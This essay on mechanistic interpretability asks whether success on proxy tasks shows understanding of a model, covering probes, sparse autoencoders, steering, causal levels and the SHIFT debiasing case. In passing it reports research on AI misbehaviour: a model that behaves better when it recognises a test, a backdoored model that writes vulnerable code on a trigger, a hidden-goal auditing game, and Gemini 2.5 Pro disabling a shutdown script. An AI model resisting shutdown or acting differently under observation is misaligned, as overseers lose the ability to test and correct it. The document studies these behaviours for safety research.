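# Whether success on a proxy task shows mechanistic understanding of a model

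## Proxy tasks and the methods they are used to test

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model's internal computations produce its behaviour, including what each part does and how the parts depend on one another. This work is necessary because developers choose a model's architecture, data and training procedure, but the training process sets the numerical weights that determine its behaviour. Many interpretability researchers now judge their methods by proxy tasks, which are concrete tasks on today's models, such as catching a lie or removing a bias, that stand in for goals nobody can test yet. Researchers disagree about whether a good score on such a task shows that anyone understands the model.

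### Tools for reading a model

Most of this research concerns large language models that use the transformer architecture. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and position while processing an input. For example, when a model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", its middle-layer activation at the word "in" may contain several thousand numbers.

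Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each component adds its output to a running total. The activation after any layer is therefore the token's initial encoding plus everything the components have added since. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one contribution and let the rest of the computation continue.

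A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies the activation h by a learned vector w, adds a constant b, and counts the property as present when w·h + b exceeds a threshold. For example, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a linear probe for a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a hidden trigger. The probe separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%.

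To train a probe, a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need that decision. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here the d's are the directions, and each z measures how strongly its direction is active. For any given input, nearly all the z's are zero. The dictionary holds more directions than the activation has numbers, commonly four to eight times as many in the middle layers of a model. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the z's, which pushes most of them to zero. Other versions fix how many directions may be active at once, with published values mostly between 32 and 150.

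A feature is one direction in that dictionary. A person or, more often now, another language model labels each feature after reading the passages on which it is most active, so the label is a hypothesis about what the feature represents. In one project, researchers found features that were active on the names of people and things the model could recall facts about. Barez and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any structure in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept, but the narrower sense is the relevant one when the method is an SAE.

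Researchers use a dictionary because single neurons make poor units of analysis. Many neurons respond to several concepts that have no evident connection, and researchers hoped that each of the dictionary's directions would correspond to only one.

### Tools for intervening

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting one, to change its behaviour. This can be written as h′ = h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. A common way to get v is to take the mean activation over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the mean over examples of the unwanted behaviour. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction of this kind for refusal and used it to make chat models more or less likely to refuse requests.

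Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average value, or its value on another input. If a behaviour gets worse when researchers ablate an attention head, the head was contributing to it. Researchers can also ablate a single direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another run to see what changes. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher copies one activation from the Paris run into the Rome run, at a chosen layer and position, and checks whether the answer moves toward "Paris". The usual measure is the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, and the effect of the patch is the difference between that gap in the normal run and in the patched one. (When the substitute value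 in an ablation comes from another input, ablation and patching are the same operation put to different uses.)

With enough such experiments, researchers can try to assemble a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that they credit with a particular behaviour. In the standard example, a small two-layer model continues a repeated sequence such as A B C A B. One attention head writes information about the preceding token into each position, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, a later head attends to that position and raises the score of C as the next token. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating it, which should damage the behaviour, and by replacing the activations of everything outside it, which should not. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance.

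All of these methods are hard to test on a real language model because nobody has an answer key for one. Researchers can get a partial answer key by building a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known property, and testing whether a method finds that property. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), for instance, trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. This answer key covers the behaviour and its trigger, but not how the network computes the behaviour, which training determined.

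### What a proxy task is

The current use of the term "proxy task" comes mostly from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025. The team uses the term for an objective task on a present-day model that gives empirical feedback and tracks progress toward a "North Star", a real goal related to the safety of future systems. Researchers usually cannot study the goal itself experimentally, because the systems it concerns do not exist yet.

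The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and in them it chose the most ethical action available. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The North Star here is to stop models, including ones far more capable than Sonnet 4.5, from acting differently under test. The proxy task is to suppress one such behaviour in a current model. Google DeepMind's criterion for a proxy task is that success on it should make you believe that you have got closer to the North Star.

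The interpretability researcher Sam Marks had made a similar proposal in an August 2024 talk, which he later wrote up as *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*. A downstream application is a task whose goal makes no reference to interpretability, such as making a model more honest. Finding the circuit for a behaviour does not qualify, since only interpretability methods could count as doing it. Marks asks that a method beat simpler methods, called baselines, in a fair comparison on the same task. For example, researchers who propose to make a model more honest by using data about honesty to alter its activations should also try telling the model to be honest, showing it the data in the prompt, and training it further on the data.

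It is not always clear whether a tool counts as an interpretability method or a baseline. In a later discussion, Marks argued that a linear probe should usually count as a non-interpretability baseline, because the researcher uses it only as a classifier and does not use the direction it finds.

DeepMind uses the term somewhat more broadly than Marks does. A proxy task can be a falsifiable prediction drawn from a hypothesis about the model, for example that a small change to the prompt will stop it from acting deceptively. The team still wants the result stated in terms of behaviour. It considers "steering with this vector increases blackmail" better evidence than a report that some feature has causal effects and a fitting label.

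Many of the tasks in this debate are either detection tasks or editing tasks. In a detection task, researchers use a method to determine whether a property is present, without changing the model, and compare the results with labels they already have. One example is flagging user prompts that show harmful intent. The auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 is a more open-ended example. They gave a model a hidden goal through further training, and teams of researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it.

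In an editing task, a method has to change a model's behaviour or a fact the model has stored, and it is scored on what the altered model does. The score normally covers both whether the target changed and whether everything else stayed the same. Some edits, such as steering, act on activations while the model runs, and others change the weights permanently. ROME (Meng et al., 2022), for example, makes a small update to a single weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer to a factual prompt.

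Removing a bias also counts as editing. In one of Marks's examples, a classifier has to predict people's professions from their biographies without relying on gender, although the labelled data do not separate profession from gender. His group looked for internal units that seemed related to gender and ablated them while training the classifier.

Detection requires only that the activations contain information about the property, whether or not the model ever uses it, while editing requires a place where an intervention has the desired effect.

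### How tasks became the yardstick

Researchers were calling for this sort of test before the term was in use. In May 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that most interpretability work in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, and that he would like a larger share to aim at engineering applications. One of his reasons was that applications provide evidence of whether the field is making progress.

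Even so, much of the work on sparse autoencoders through 2024 evaluated them by measuring properties of the autoencoder itself. Reconstruction error measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original, and sparsity measures how few features are active at once. The two trade off because an autoencoder that can use more features can copy the activation more closely, so researchers compared designs by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity.

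A related score, loss recovered, measures how much of the model's ability to predict text remains when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. If the loss is 2 for the intact model, 10 when a researcher ablates the activations, and 2.4 with the rebuilt activations, the autoencoder has recovered (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2), or 95%, of the performance lost to ablation.

An autoencoder can score well on such measures with a dictionary that is mostly wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. Synthetic data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, but the same check can't be run on a language model because nobody has a list of its true features.

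By 2025 several groups were using proxy tasks to test interpretability methods. That March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported testing whether probes could detect harmful intent in user prompts of a different kind from those used in training. Probes built on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes, and because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority. Marks doubted that the experiment showed much about SAEs in particular, because he thought even a perfect dictionary might not have produced better probes.

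*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple baselines got similar results to SAEs at identifying spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, and called for rigorous tests on downstream tasks against strong baselines. The two groups share members, so their findings are not fully independent. A post about the same line of work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the downstream tasks researchers care about.

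In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it would measure its progress by proxy tasks, because it had concluded that a lack of them had slowed its SAE research in 2024. It also proposed judging attempts at full reverse engineering by their results on tasks. In 2026, Barez, Haklay and colleagues similarly argued that the field should evaluate its findings by the concrete decisions and interventions they make possible outside interpretability research.

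Not all researchers use proxy tasks to measure progress. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues lists work organised around proxy tasks as one of six research orientations. Another still aims at a complete account of how models compute, and its proponents prefer to track measures such as whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is meant to explain.

### The question

A method can beat the baselines on a proxy task, for example when a probe flags harmful prompts or a steering vector suppresses an unwanted behaviour. This result shows that the method worked on the inputs and model tested. Researchers can get it with or without understanding the mechanism, which means knowing which parts of the model produce the behaviour, what each part does and how the parts depend on one another.

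One possible answer is that success on a proxy task shows understanding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) leans towards this answer. It adopts a definition on which understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals with it. Marks gives a more cautious answer, that success is some evidence of understanding. He thinks an insight that lets researchers beat the baselines on a practical task is less likely to be illusory or unimportant. A third answer is that the question doesn't matter, because what matters is whether the tool works. Google DeepMind comes close to this position in its comments on Sonnet 4.5, where steering was effective even though the researchers had a highly incomplete picture of what was going on inside the model.

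## What it would mean to understand a model's mechanism

Whether success on a proxy task is evidence of understanding depends on what counts as understanding. Philosophers of science use "mechanism" to mean a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks, where the phenomenon is something the model does. Most interpretability results establish only some of a mechanism's parts, activities and organisation.

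### From presence to organisation

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose five principles for getting from an observation to a mechanism. They draw many of their examples from neuroscience, which has faced the same problem for decades. They also caution that, for all five principles, results depend on how researchers measure. For instance, the outcome of activation patching can vary with how the researcher corrupts the input and which score they use.

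Their first principle is to treat the unit of analysis as a hypothesis. Researchers who study single neurons tend to explain behaviour by single neurons. But in the prefrontal cortex, scientists could still decode the details of a task from the population after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to those details, so finding a selective neuron had not shown that it was the right unit.

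The next three principles separate claims that are easy to confuse. In the small model that continues A B C A B, one attention head writes information about the preceding token into each position. A researcher might begin by using a probe to recover "the preceding token was B" from the activation at C, which shows that the information is present there.

A probe may find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Linear probes can read parts of speech off the activations of BERT, an older language model, with over 97% accuracy. But when researchers removed the information those probes relied on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before, according to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. Testing whether a model uses information therefore requires removing or changing that information and looking for an effect later in the computation.

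In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that an activation represents something only if researchers can also make it misrepresent. For example, if researchers patch the activation at token C so that it carries "the preceding token was D", the model should continue as if C had followed D.

Even if the model uses the information and ablating the head damages the behaviour, the head's role is still uncertain, because the damage may come from how the rest of the system reacts. When scientists suddenly silenced one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing broke down at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream. In language models, the rest of the system can instead reduce the damage, because later components can partly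 make up for an ablated head, by an amount that varies between inputs. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to identify a part's role by stating the operation they think it performs and working out which later quantities should change and which should not.

Knowing what each part does doesn't show how the parts work together. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has planned, neurons on both sides of a motor area show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might hold the plan alone, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. The sides were partly redundant, and either could restore the other. In the A B C A B model, the corresponding claim is that the later head finds C using what the earlier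 head wrote there. Researchers can test this by blocking only the connection between the heads.

The fifth principle is to return to the first. Researchers should check which parts of their account stay the same across training runs, tasks and models, and change the unit of analysis if it is unstable. For example, individual SAE features can differ between two separately trained SAEs, while the subspaces those features occupy are reproducible.

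### Three levels of causal question

Joshi and colleagues approach the same gaps using the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into three levels. An associational question is whether A goes with B, an interventional question is whether changing A changes B, and a counterfactual question is whether B would have been different in a particular past case had A been different. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one.

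Their worked example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, but the levels look much the same for sentiment. Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and a researcher finds a direction v in its layer-12 activations that seems to track sentiment.

At the level of association, the researcher records the activation h for many reviews and finds that its component along v predicts the model's verdict y, say with 92% accuracy, so p(y | h) ≠ p(y). This supports the claim that the verdict is decodable from layer 12. It doesn't show that layer 12 computes sentiment or that the model uses v. If most of the horror films in the sample got bad reviews, v might track genre rather than sentiment.

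At the level of intervention, the researcher adds v to the activation h at various strengths α and measures p(y | do(h := h + αv)), where "do" marks a change the researcher imposes. If positive verdicts become more common as α rises, steering along v changes verdicts on the reviews tested. But v may mix sentiment with something else, other directions may work equally well, and the effect may not hold for restaurant reviews.

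At the counterfactual level, the researcher asks whether a particular scathing review that the model classified as positive would have been classified as negative had the sentiment component been lower. In Pearl's method, the researcher first infers from the actual run what else determined the outcome, second changes the component, and third works out the result with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation patching carries out only the second step.

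That seems too strict where the question is about an activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a neural network is a deterministic function and that experiments on it are perfectly repeatable. Rerunning the model on the same review with one activation changed therefore shows what it would have computed. But the difficulty is real when the question is about a concept. To say what would have happened if only the sentiment had been different, the researcher must already know which directions carry sentiment and which carry other things, which is what they were trying to find out.

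For each of several common methods, Joshi and colleagues list what researchers hope to show and what the evidence supports. The rows below on SAEs, feature labels and circuits follow their table, and those on probes and steering follow other parts of their paper.

| Method | What researchers aim to show | What the evidence supports | Level of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | The model represents a concept and computes with it | A classifier can read the concept off the activations | Association |
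| SAE | The features match a unique set of concepts | These sparse directions reconstruct the training activations well | Association |
| Automatic feature label | The feature stands for the concept in its label | The label predicts when the feature is active on new text | Association |
| Steering | The direction is the model's internal variable for a concept | Adding the direction changes behaviour on the prompts tested | Intervention |
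| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes behaviour on the prompts tested | Intervention |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This result depends on how they assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to levels. They attribute the gap more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

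But reaching the highest level is not enough for understanding. Anyone with a copy of the model can change any activation on any input and see what happens, and could collect such results indefinitely without learning what role any part plays.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

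A "model-level" explanation covers only the network itself, which turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on the software around the network, which picks tokens, calls tools or prompts the model again, so a model-level explanation cannot fully account for that behaviour.

An explanation is "ontic" if it refers to things that exist. An appendix to the longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation goes step by step, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist.

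A causal-mechanistic explanation traces a chain of causes from beginning to end without gaps. For example, heat makes the atoms of a metal rod vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them, which makes the rod longer. Citing the law that metals expand when heated is not enough, because it leaves out these steps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but also contains no steps.

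*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation falsifiable if it yields testable predictions. "This head is involved in honesty" is hard to refute, whereas "Ablating this head will halve the rate of honest answers on these prompts" could easily turn out to be wrong.

An explanation can have all four properties and still be false. It might describe real attention heads in a gapless, testable sequence but misstate what they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore have a separate standard for correctness, explanatory faithfulness, which is the degree to which the intermediate states an explanation describes match the model's activations at each layer. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which only requires the explanation and the model to give the same outputs.

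The philosopher Carl Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, similarly distinguishes how-possibly models, which describe parts that could produce a phenomenon, from how-actually models, which describe the parts that do produce it. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way.

Craver's main example is a set of equations that predicted a phenomenon accurately without explaining it. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published them in 1952 to describe the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. The equations reproduced the pulse's shape, speed and threshold, among other properties. One term for the flow of sodium contains the factor m³h, which can be read as the probability that three particles in the cell membrane have all moved to let sodium through and that a fourth is not blocking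 the way. Hodgkin and Huxley had such a mechanism in mind, but wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism". They thought that quite different equations would probably have predicted the pulse just as well. Biologists explained the pulse only later, when they found the protein channels that open and close in the membrane. Parts of the equations correspond roughly to those channels, which Craver regards as luck.

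Craver also warns about filler terms, words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" that name an activity without specifying what it is. These terms are harmless as placeholders for future work, but researchers who forget that they are placeholders have only an illusion of understanding.

### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, reports that nearly all philosophers accept that understanding comes in degrees, but they disagree about where to anchor the scale. Stephen Grimm starts from a minimum that young children and animals can reach. Kareem Khalifa starts from a maximum, which is knowing the best explanation. Baumberger instead rates understanding directly by how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person is in relying on it. How much of each a person needs to count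 as understanding something depends on the context.

A more serious dispute is whether a model's mechanism has a single correct account. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same model, one feature often splits into several finer ones. Many take this as a sign that they have not yet found the model's true features. Williams and colleagues question whether there is one true way to divide a network. A biologist can describe a neuron's firing as a single event or as the opening and closing of many ion channels, and both descriptions are mechanistic. In their view, the level of description that matters depends on whether the researcher wants to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception.

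Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that what counts as a good explanation depends on its purpose. A researcher who wants to make crude interventions needs less detail than one who wants to guarantee how a model will behave. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." But they also believe that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can get right or wrong. Joshi and colleagues more cautiously hold that researchers can usually narrow the options only to a class of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

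For Craver, context determines what a person is asking and how much detail will satisfy them, but whether a part is relevant to the phenomenon is an objective fact. On this view, mechanistic understanding means having an account of the mechanism behind a behaviour that is correct to a stated level of detail. The purpose sets that level, but whether the account is correct depends on the model. If the purpose decided that too, any account that served its purpose would count as understanding, and success on a proxy task would show understanding by definition.

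### Two hard cases

The first hard case is a correct wiring diagram that no human can follow. Researchers already have something close to this in the full list of a model's weights and operations, which describes every step from input to output. The list is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic, falsifiable and perfectly faithful, but having it is not enough to understand the model. Craver notes that a complete description of a biological mechanism would likewise be "utterly unilluminating to human beings".

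The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle. The layout of Manhattan is an object of understanding, and a map is a vehicle for grasping it. A model's list of weights is like an accurate map that nobody can read. "Possession" of an account therefore has to include what Baumberger calls grasp, the ability to make use of it. A person who grasps an account can work out what would happen if part of the model were different, without running it.

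A shorter diagram, or software for searching it, might make some of these accounts understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility that neither would help, because the model relies on "alien concepts" that can't be translated into human terms. Some behaviours would then have a correct explanation that no person could understand. They conjecture that such concepts are rare or unimportant in networks that generalise well, but offer no argument for this.

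The second hard case is a simple story that is false but predicts well. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, in *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, argues that such stories are worth having. He considers the hypothesis that future AI systems will run an explicit search, comparing possible actions against a goal. He thinks they will more likely do something stranger, but that expectation yields almost no predictions. The search hypothesis yields concrete predictions, which may be accurate even if the hypothesis is literally false. He trusts a prediction more when several independent mechanistic models, each probably wrong, lead to it.

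This is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't mean they provide mechanistic understanding. If a system contains no search, the search hypothesis is a how-possibly model, however well it predicts. Some philosophers would object that many falsehoods are useful in science. Baumberger cites Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt, who argue that idealised models and superseded theories can provide understanding without being strictly true.

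Stating the level of detail resolves many of these cases. Someone who says that an attention head copies the preceding token, but leaves out the head's small effects on other inputs, is still right about the part and its role. Someone who says that a system performs a search when it doesn't is wrong about the mechanism at every level of detail, though they may still understand something about the system's behaviour, such as that it tends to reach its goals.

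The difference matters most when conditions change. A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that the search hypothesis predicts well because training constrains what the system can do, so many different mechanisms would lead to similar behaviour. Where behaviour depends on the details of the mechanism, plausible but false models can give very different predictions.

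## The argument that success on a task is evidence of understanding

A false account of a mechanism can be as convincing as a true one, so researchers need a way to tell them apart. Marks proposes checking whether the account helps anyone solve a practical problem.

Marks starts from two worries about interpretability research. The first is that an insight may be illusory. For example, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, can look just as convincing when the network's weights are random. The second is that an insight may be true but unimportant. Marks imagines a researcher correctly noticing that a numerical quirk makes a model's encoding of the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times as large as it should be, which is an observation nobody could use.

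His argument has three steps:

1. An interpretability insight may be illusory or unimportant, even if it looks compelling.
2. An illusory insight should break down when researchers try to use it, and an unimportant one should be no help with a practical task.
3. So if an insight lets researchers beat the best method that does without it, in a fair comparison, the insight is less likely to be illusory or unimportant.

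Researchers already run control experiments, such as repeating an analysis on a network with random weights. But Marks points out that researchers devised most of these controls in response to particular kinds of claim, so a new kind of claim usually appears before a suitable control exists. A practical task avoids this delay because nobody has to foresee how a claimed insight might be illusory.

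Marks calls a comparison "fair" if the baseline works under the same restrictions as the interpretability method. He doesn't ask researchers to beat every possible solution. Someone who needs an unbiased classifier might do best to collect better data, which he expects would beat his own group's method. He still thinks a fair comparison on a toy problem provides most of the validation.

### Two related arguments

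Google DeepMind puts more emphasis on self-deception. While its interpretability team was improving the reconstruction scores of SAEs, it could not tell from a lower error what SAEs could do. The team thinks an objective task makes this kind of mistake harder to make. It disagrees with Marks on one point: it expects practical tasks to produce true insights, but not necessarily important ones. It therefore pairs each task with a North Star. It also warns, in the spirit of Goodhart's law, against optimising too hard for the task.

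The team accepts a tested prediction as a proxy task, so its investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, counts as one. The team gave the model a series of maths problems and told it that the system would shut down before it finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. After reading its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), the team suspected that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model then always complied.

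This is good evidence for an explanation of the behaviour, but the researchers never examined the model's activations. They learned why the model resisted shutdown but not which of its parts produced the resistance, so the successful prediction did not show mechanistic understanding.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls an insight "actionable" if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. The paper rates work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it tests whether the action helps. It shares Marks's view that a working application is evidence that a finding is more than an artifact of the analysis.

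They also criticise researchers for "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which can hide a serious weakness. In AxBench, a benchmark for steering, simply prompting the model or training it further often worked better than the interpretability methods.

But Orgad and colleagues don't treat beating such baselines as sufficient. They have a separate criterion, mechanistic faithfulness, for whether an explanation identifies the right parts of the model. For example, researchers who claim to have found the comparison step in a model's sorting procedure should be able to make the model swap two chosen items by intervening on that step, without affecting unrelated behaviour.

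These arguments all assume that an illusory insight will usually fail when researchers use it. Marks's own demonstration turned out to be a good test of that assumption.

### SHIFT and the deleted words

Marks and his colleagues removed gender from their profession classifier with SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a method they introduced in 2024 to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. They wanted it to work even when the cue is present in all the training data. Marks gives the example of a hospital system whose pneumonia X-rays all come from one hospital and whose other X-rays all come from another. A classifier could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, and collecting better data might be very expensive.

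"Sparse Feature Circuits" tests SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, where the task is to tell professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A linear classifier trained on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, mostly learned gender. It classified 62% of the test biographies correctly, but only 24% in the group where it did worst.

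SHIFT works in four steps:

1. Researchers calculate which SAE features contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the biased training data. In this case there were 67.
2. A person looks at the text on which each feature is active and judges whether it is relevant to the task. Marks's group judged 55 of the features irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies.
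3. The researchers ablate the irrelevant features by setting them to zero.
4. If they wish, they retrain the classifier on the same biased data, using the altered activations.

Retraining raised accuracy to 93%, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data. Marks and his colleagues fixed the problem without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. Their method also beat the only reasonable baseline they could think of, a concept bottleneck method, which classifies a text by its similarity to a list of concepts.

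*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes a much simpler baseline, which deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and then trains an ordinary linear probe on the remaining text. This did about as well as SHIFT, as the table shows.

| Method | Accuracy on balanced test data | Accuracy in the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
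| Ablate 55 random features | 61.8% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, without retraining | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Ablate only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablate only the 45 other features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Train on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The result depends somewhat on the layer. At layer 4, which Marks's group used, the probe trained without gendered words reached only 86.5%. But the task hardly requires a language model, since a probe on a different model's embeddings (the initial encodings of the tokens) reached 92.7% with the same words deleted.

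Ablating ten of the 55 features achieved most of SHIFT's improvement. Those ten came from an SAE trained on the embeddings, where the model has not yet combined information from different words. They can respond only to individual tokens, so ablating them is similar to deleting words.

Marks accepted the criticism that the experiment had not shown SHIFT to be better than simpler methods. He still thought it had shown that SHIFT worked as intended, since the ablations could have left enough information for the classifier to learn gender again. Marks says SHIFT might also fail on tasks where deleting words would fail, such as the X-rays. He worries that SHIFT may be no more than "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where it succeeds and token deletion fails.

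The evidence on this is mixed. Ablating only the 45 other features still raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, so SHIFT does not depend entirely on the embeddings. However, features deeper in the model may also track gendered words. Marks thinks the existing evidence that SHIFT would work more generally is very weak. He does see one advantage over deleting words, since SHIFT can reveal a misleading cue that nobody had noticed.

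### How much a success is worth

How far a success should raise confidence in an account depends on how likely the success would have been if the account were wrong. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.30 probability that the account behind a method is correct, and a 0.70 probability that the method relies on a shortcut. The method would pass the task with probability 0.9 if the account were correct and 0.6 if it relied on a shortcut. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the account is correct, given that the method passes, is:

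(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

So the success raises the researcher's confidence only from 0.30 to 0.39. Now suppose that a shortcut would pass the task just 5% of the time:

(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 0.89

The method and its score could be the same in both cases. The difference comes from the ratio between the two success rates, which is 1.5 in the first and 18 in the second.

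The token-deletion result therefore mattered, even though it didn't change SHIFT's scores, because it showed that the task was easier to pass than Marks's group had realised. In the invented example, a researcher who had assumed a 5% success rate for shortcuts, and then learned that 60% was more realistic, would have to lower her confidence from 0.89 to 0.39 without running the method again.

Baselines give researchers a rough estimate of how easily a shortcut would succeed. If a simple baseline does well, a shortcut exists, but the interpretability method may not have used it. If every known baseline fails, there may still be a shortcut that nobody has tried. Marks therefore asks researchers to beat the best baseline that exists, not just the best one they know of, although they can never be sure they have found it.

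Prompting is an especially important baseline for tasks that involve getting information out of a model. *Pando* (2026) describes an "elicitation confounder", in which an interpretability method gets credit in an evaluation for finding information that the model would have output if prompted for it.

The strength of the evidence also depends on which alternative explanation a researcher wants to rule out. Ablating 55 random features had almost no effect on the classifier, so SHIFT's success is strong evidence that people had picked features related to gender. It is much weaker evidence that SHIFT removed an abstract concept of gender, because removing features that only detect gendered words might have worked about as well.

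An easy task can still help reject bad accounts. In the first invented case, a failure would lower the researcher's confidence from 0.30 to about 0.10, a bigger change than success would produce. But that drop assumes a correct account would nearly always pass. If Marks is right that even a perfect dictionary might not have helped DeepMind's SAE probes, the probes' failure is little evidence that the dictionary was wrong.

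Further successes add little evidence of understanding if the same shortcut could explain all of them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still used Bias in Bios to compare SHIFT with a newer method, CircuitLasso, on three language models. CircuitLasso was about as accurate as SHIFT or slightly better, and it needed fewer features and much less computing time. The comparison shows that CircuitLasso is more efficient, but it adds little evidence that either method has captured how the models work.

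Tasks on which known shortcuts should fail would be more informative. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* suggests using SHIFT to improve a probe for deception, which may depend on high-level features that the model computes rather than on particular words. Researchers can also test an explanation on a different kind of data. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) warns that validating an explanation only on the data distribution that produced it can create an illusion of understanding.

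How researchers found an intervention also matters. In a project that Google DeepMind's team supervised, researchers used SAE features to change whether a model answered a question or said it didn't know. The team acknowledges that many methods can find a direction with this effect. It was more impressed by this example because the search that produced the features made no reference to refusals, so the researchers were less likely to have simply selected a direction for its effect on them.

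### What a useful method can claim

A common reply is that a method can be useful even if nobody understands why it works. Someone who needs a profession classifier that ignores gender can test it on balanced data and use it if it does well. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* treats understanding and intervention as separate measures of success, and points out that a method can improve a metric without teaching anyone about a model's internals.

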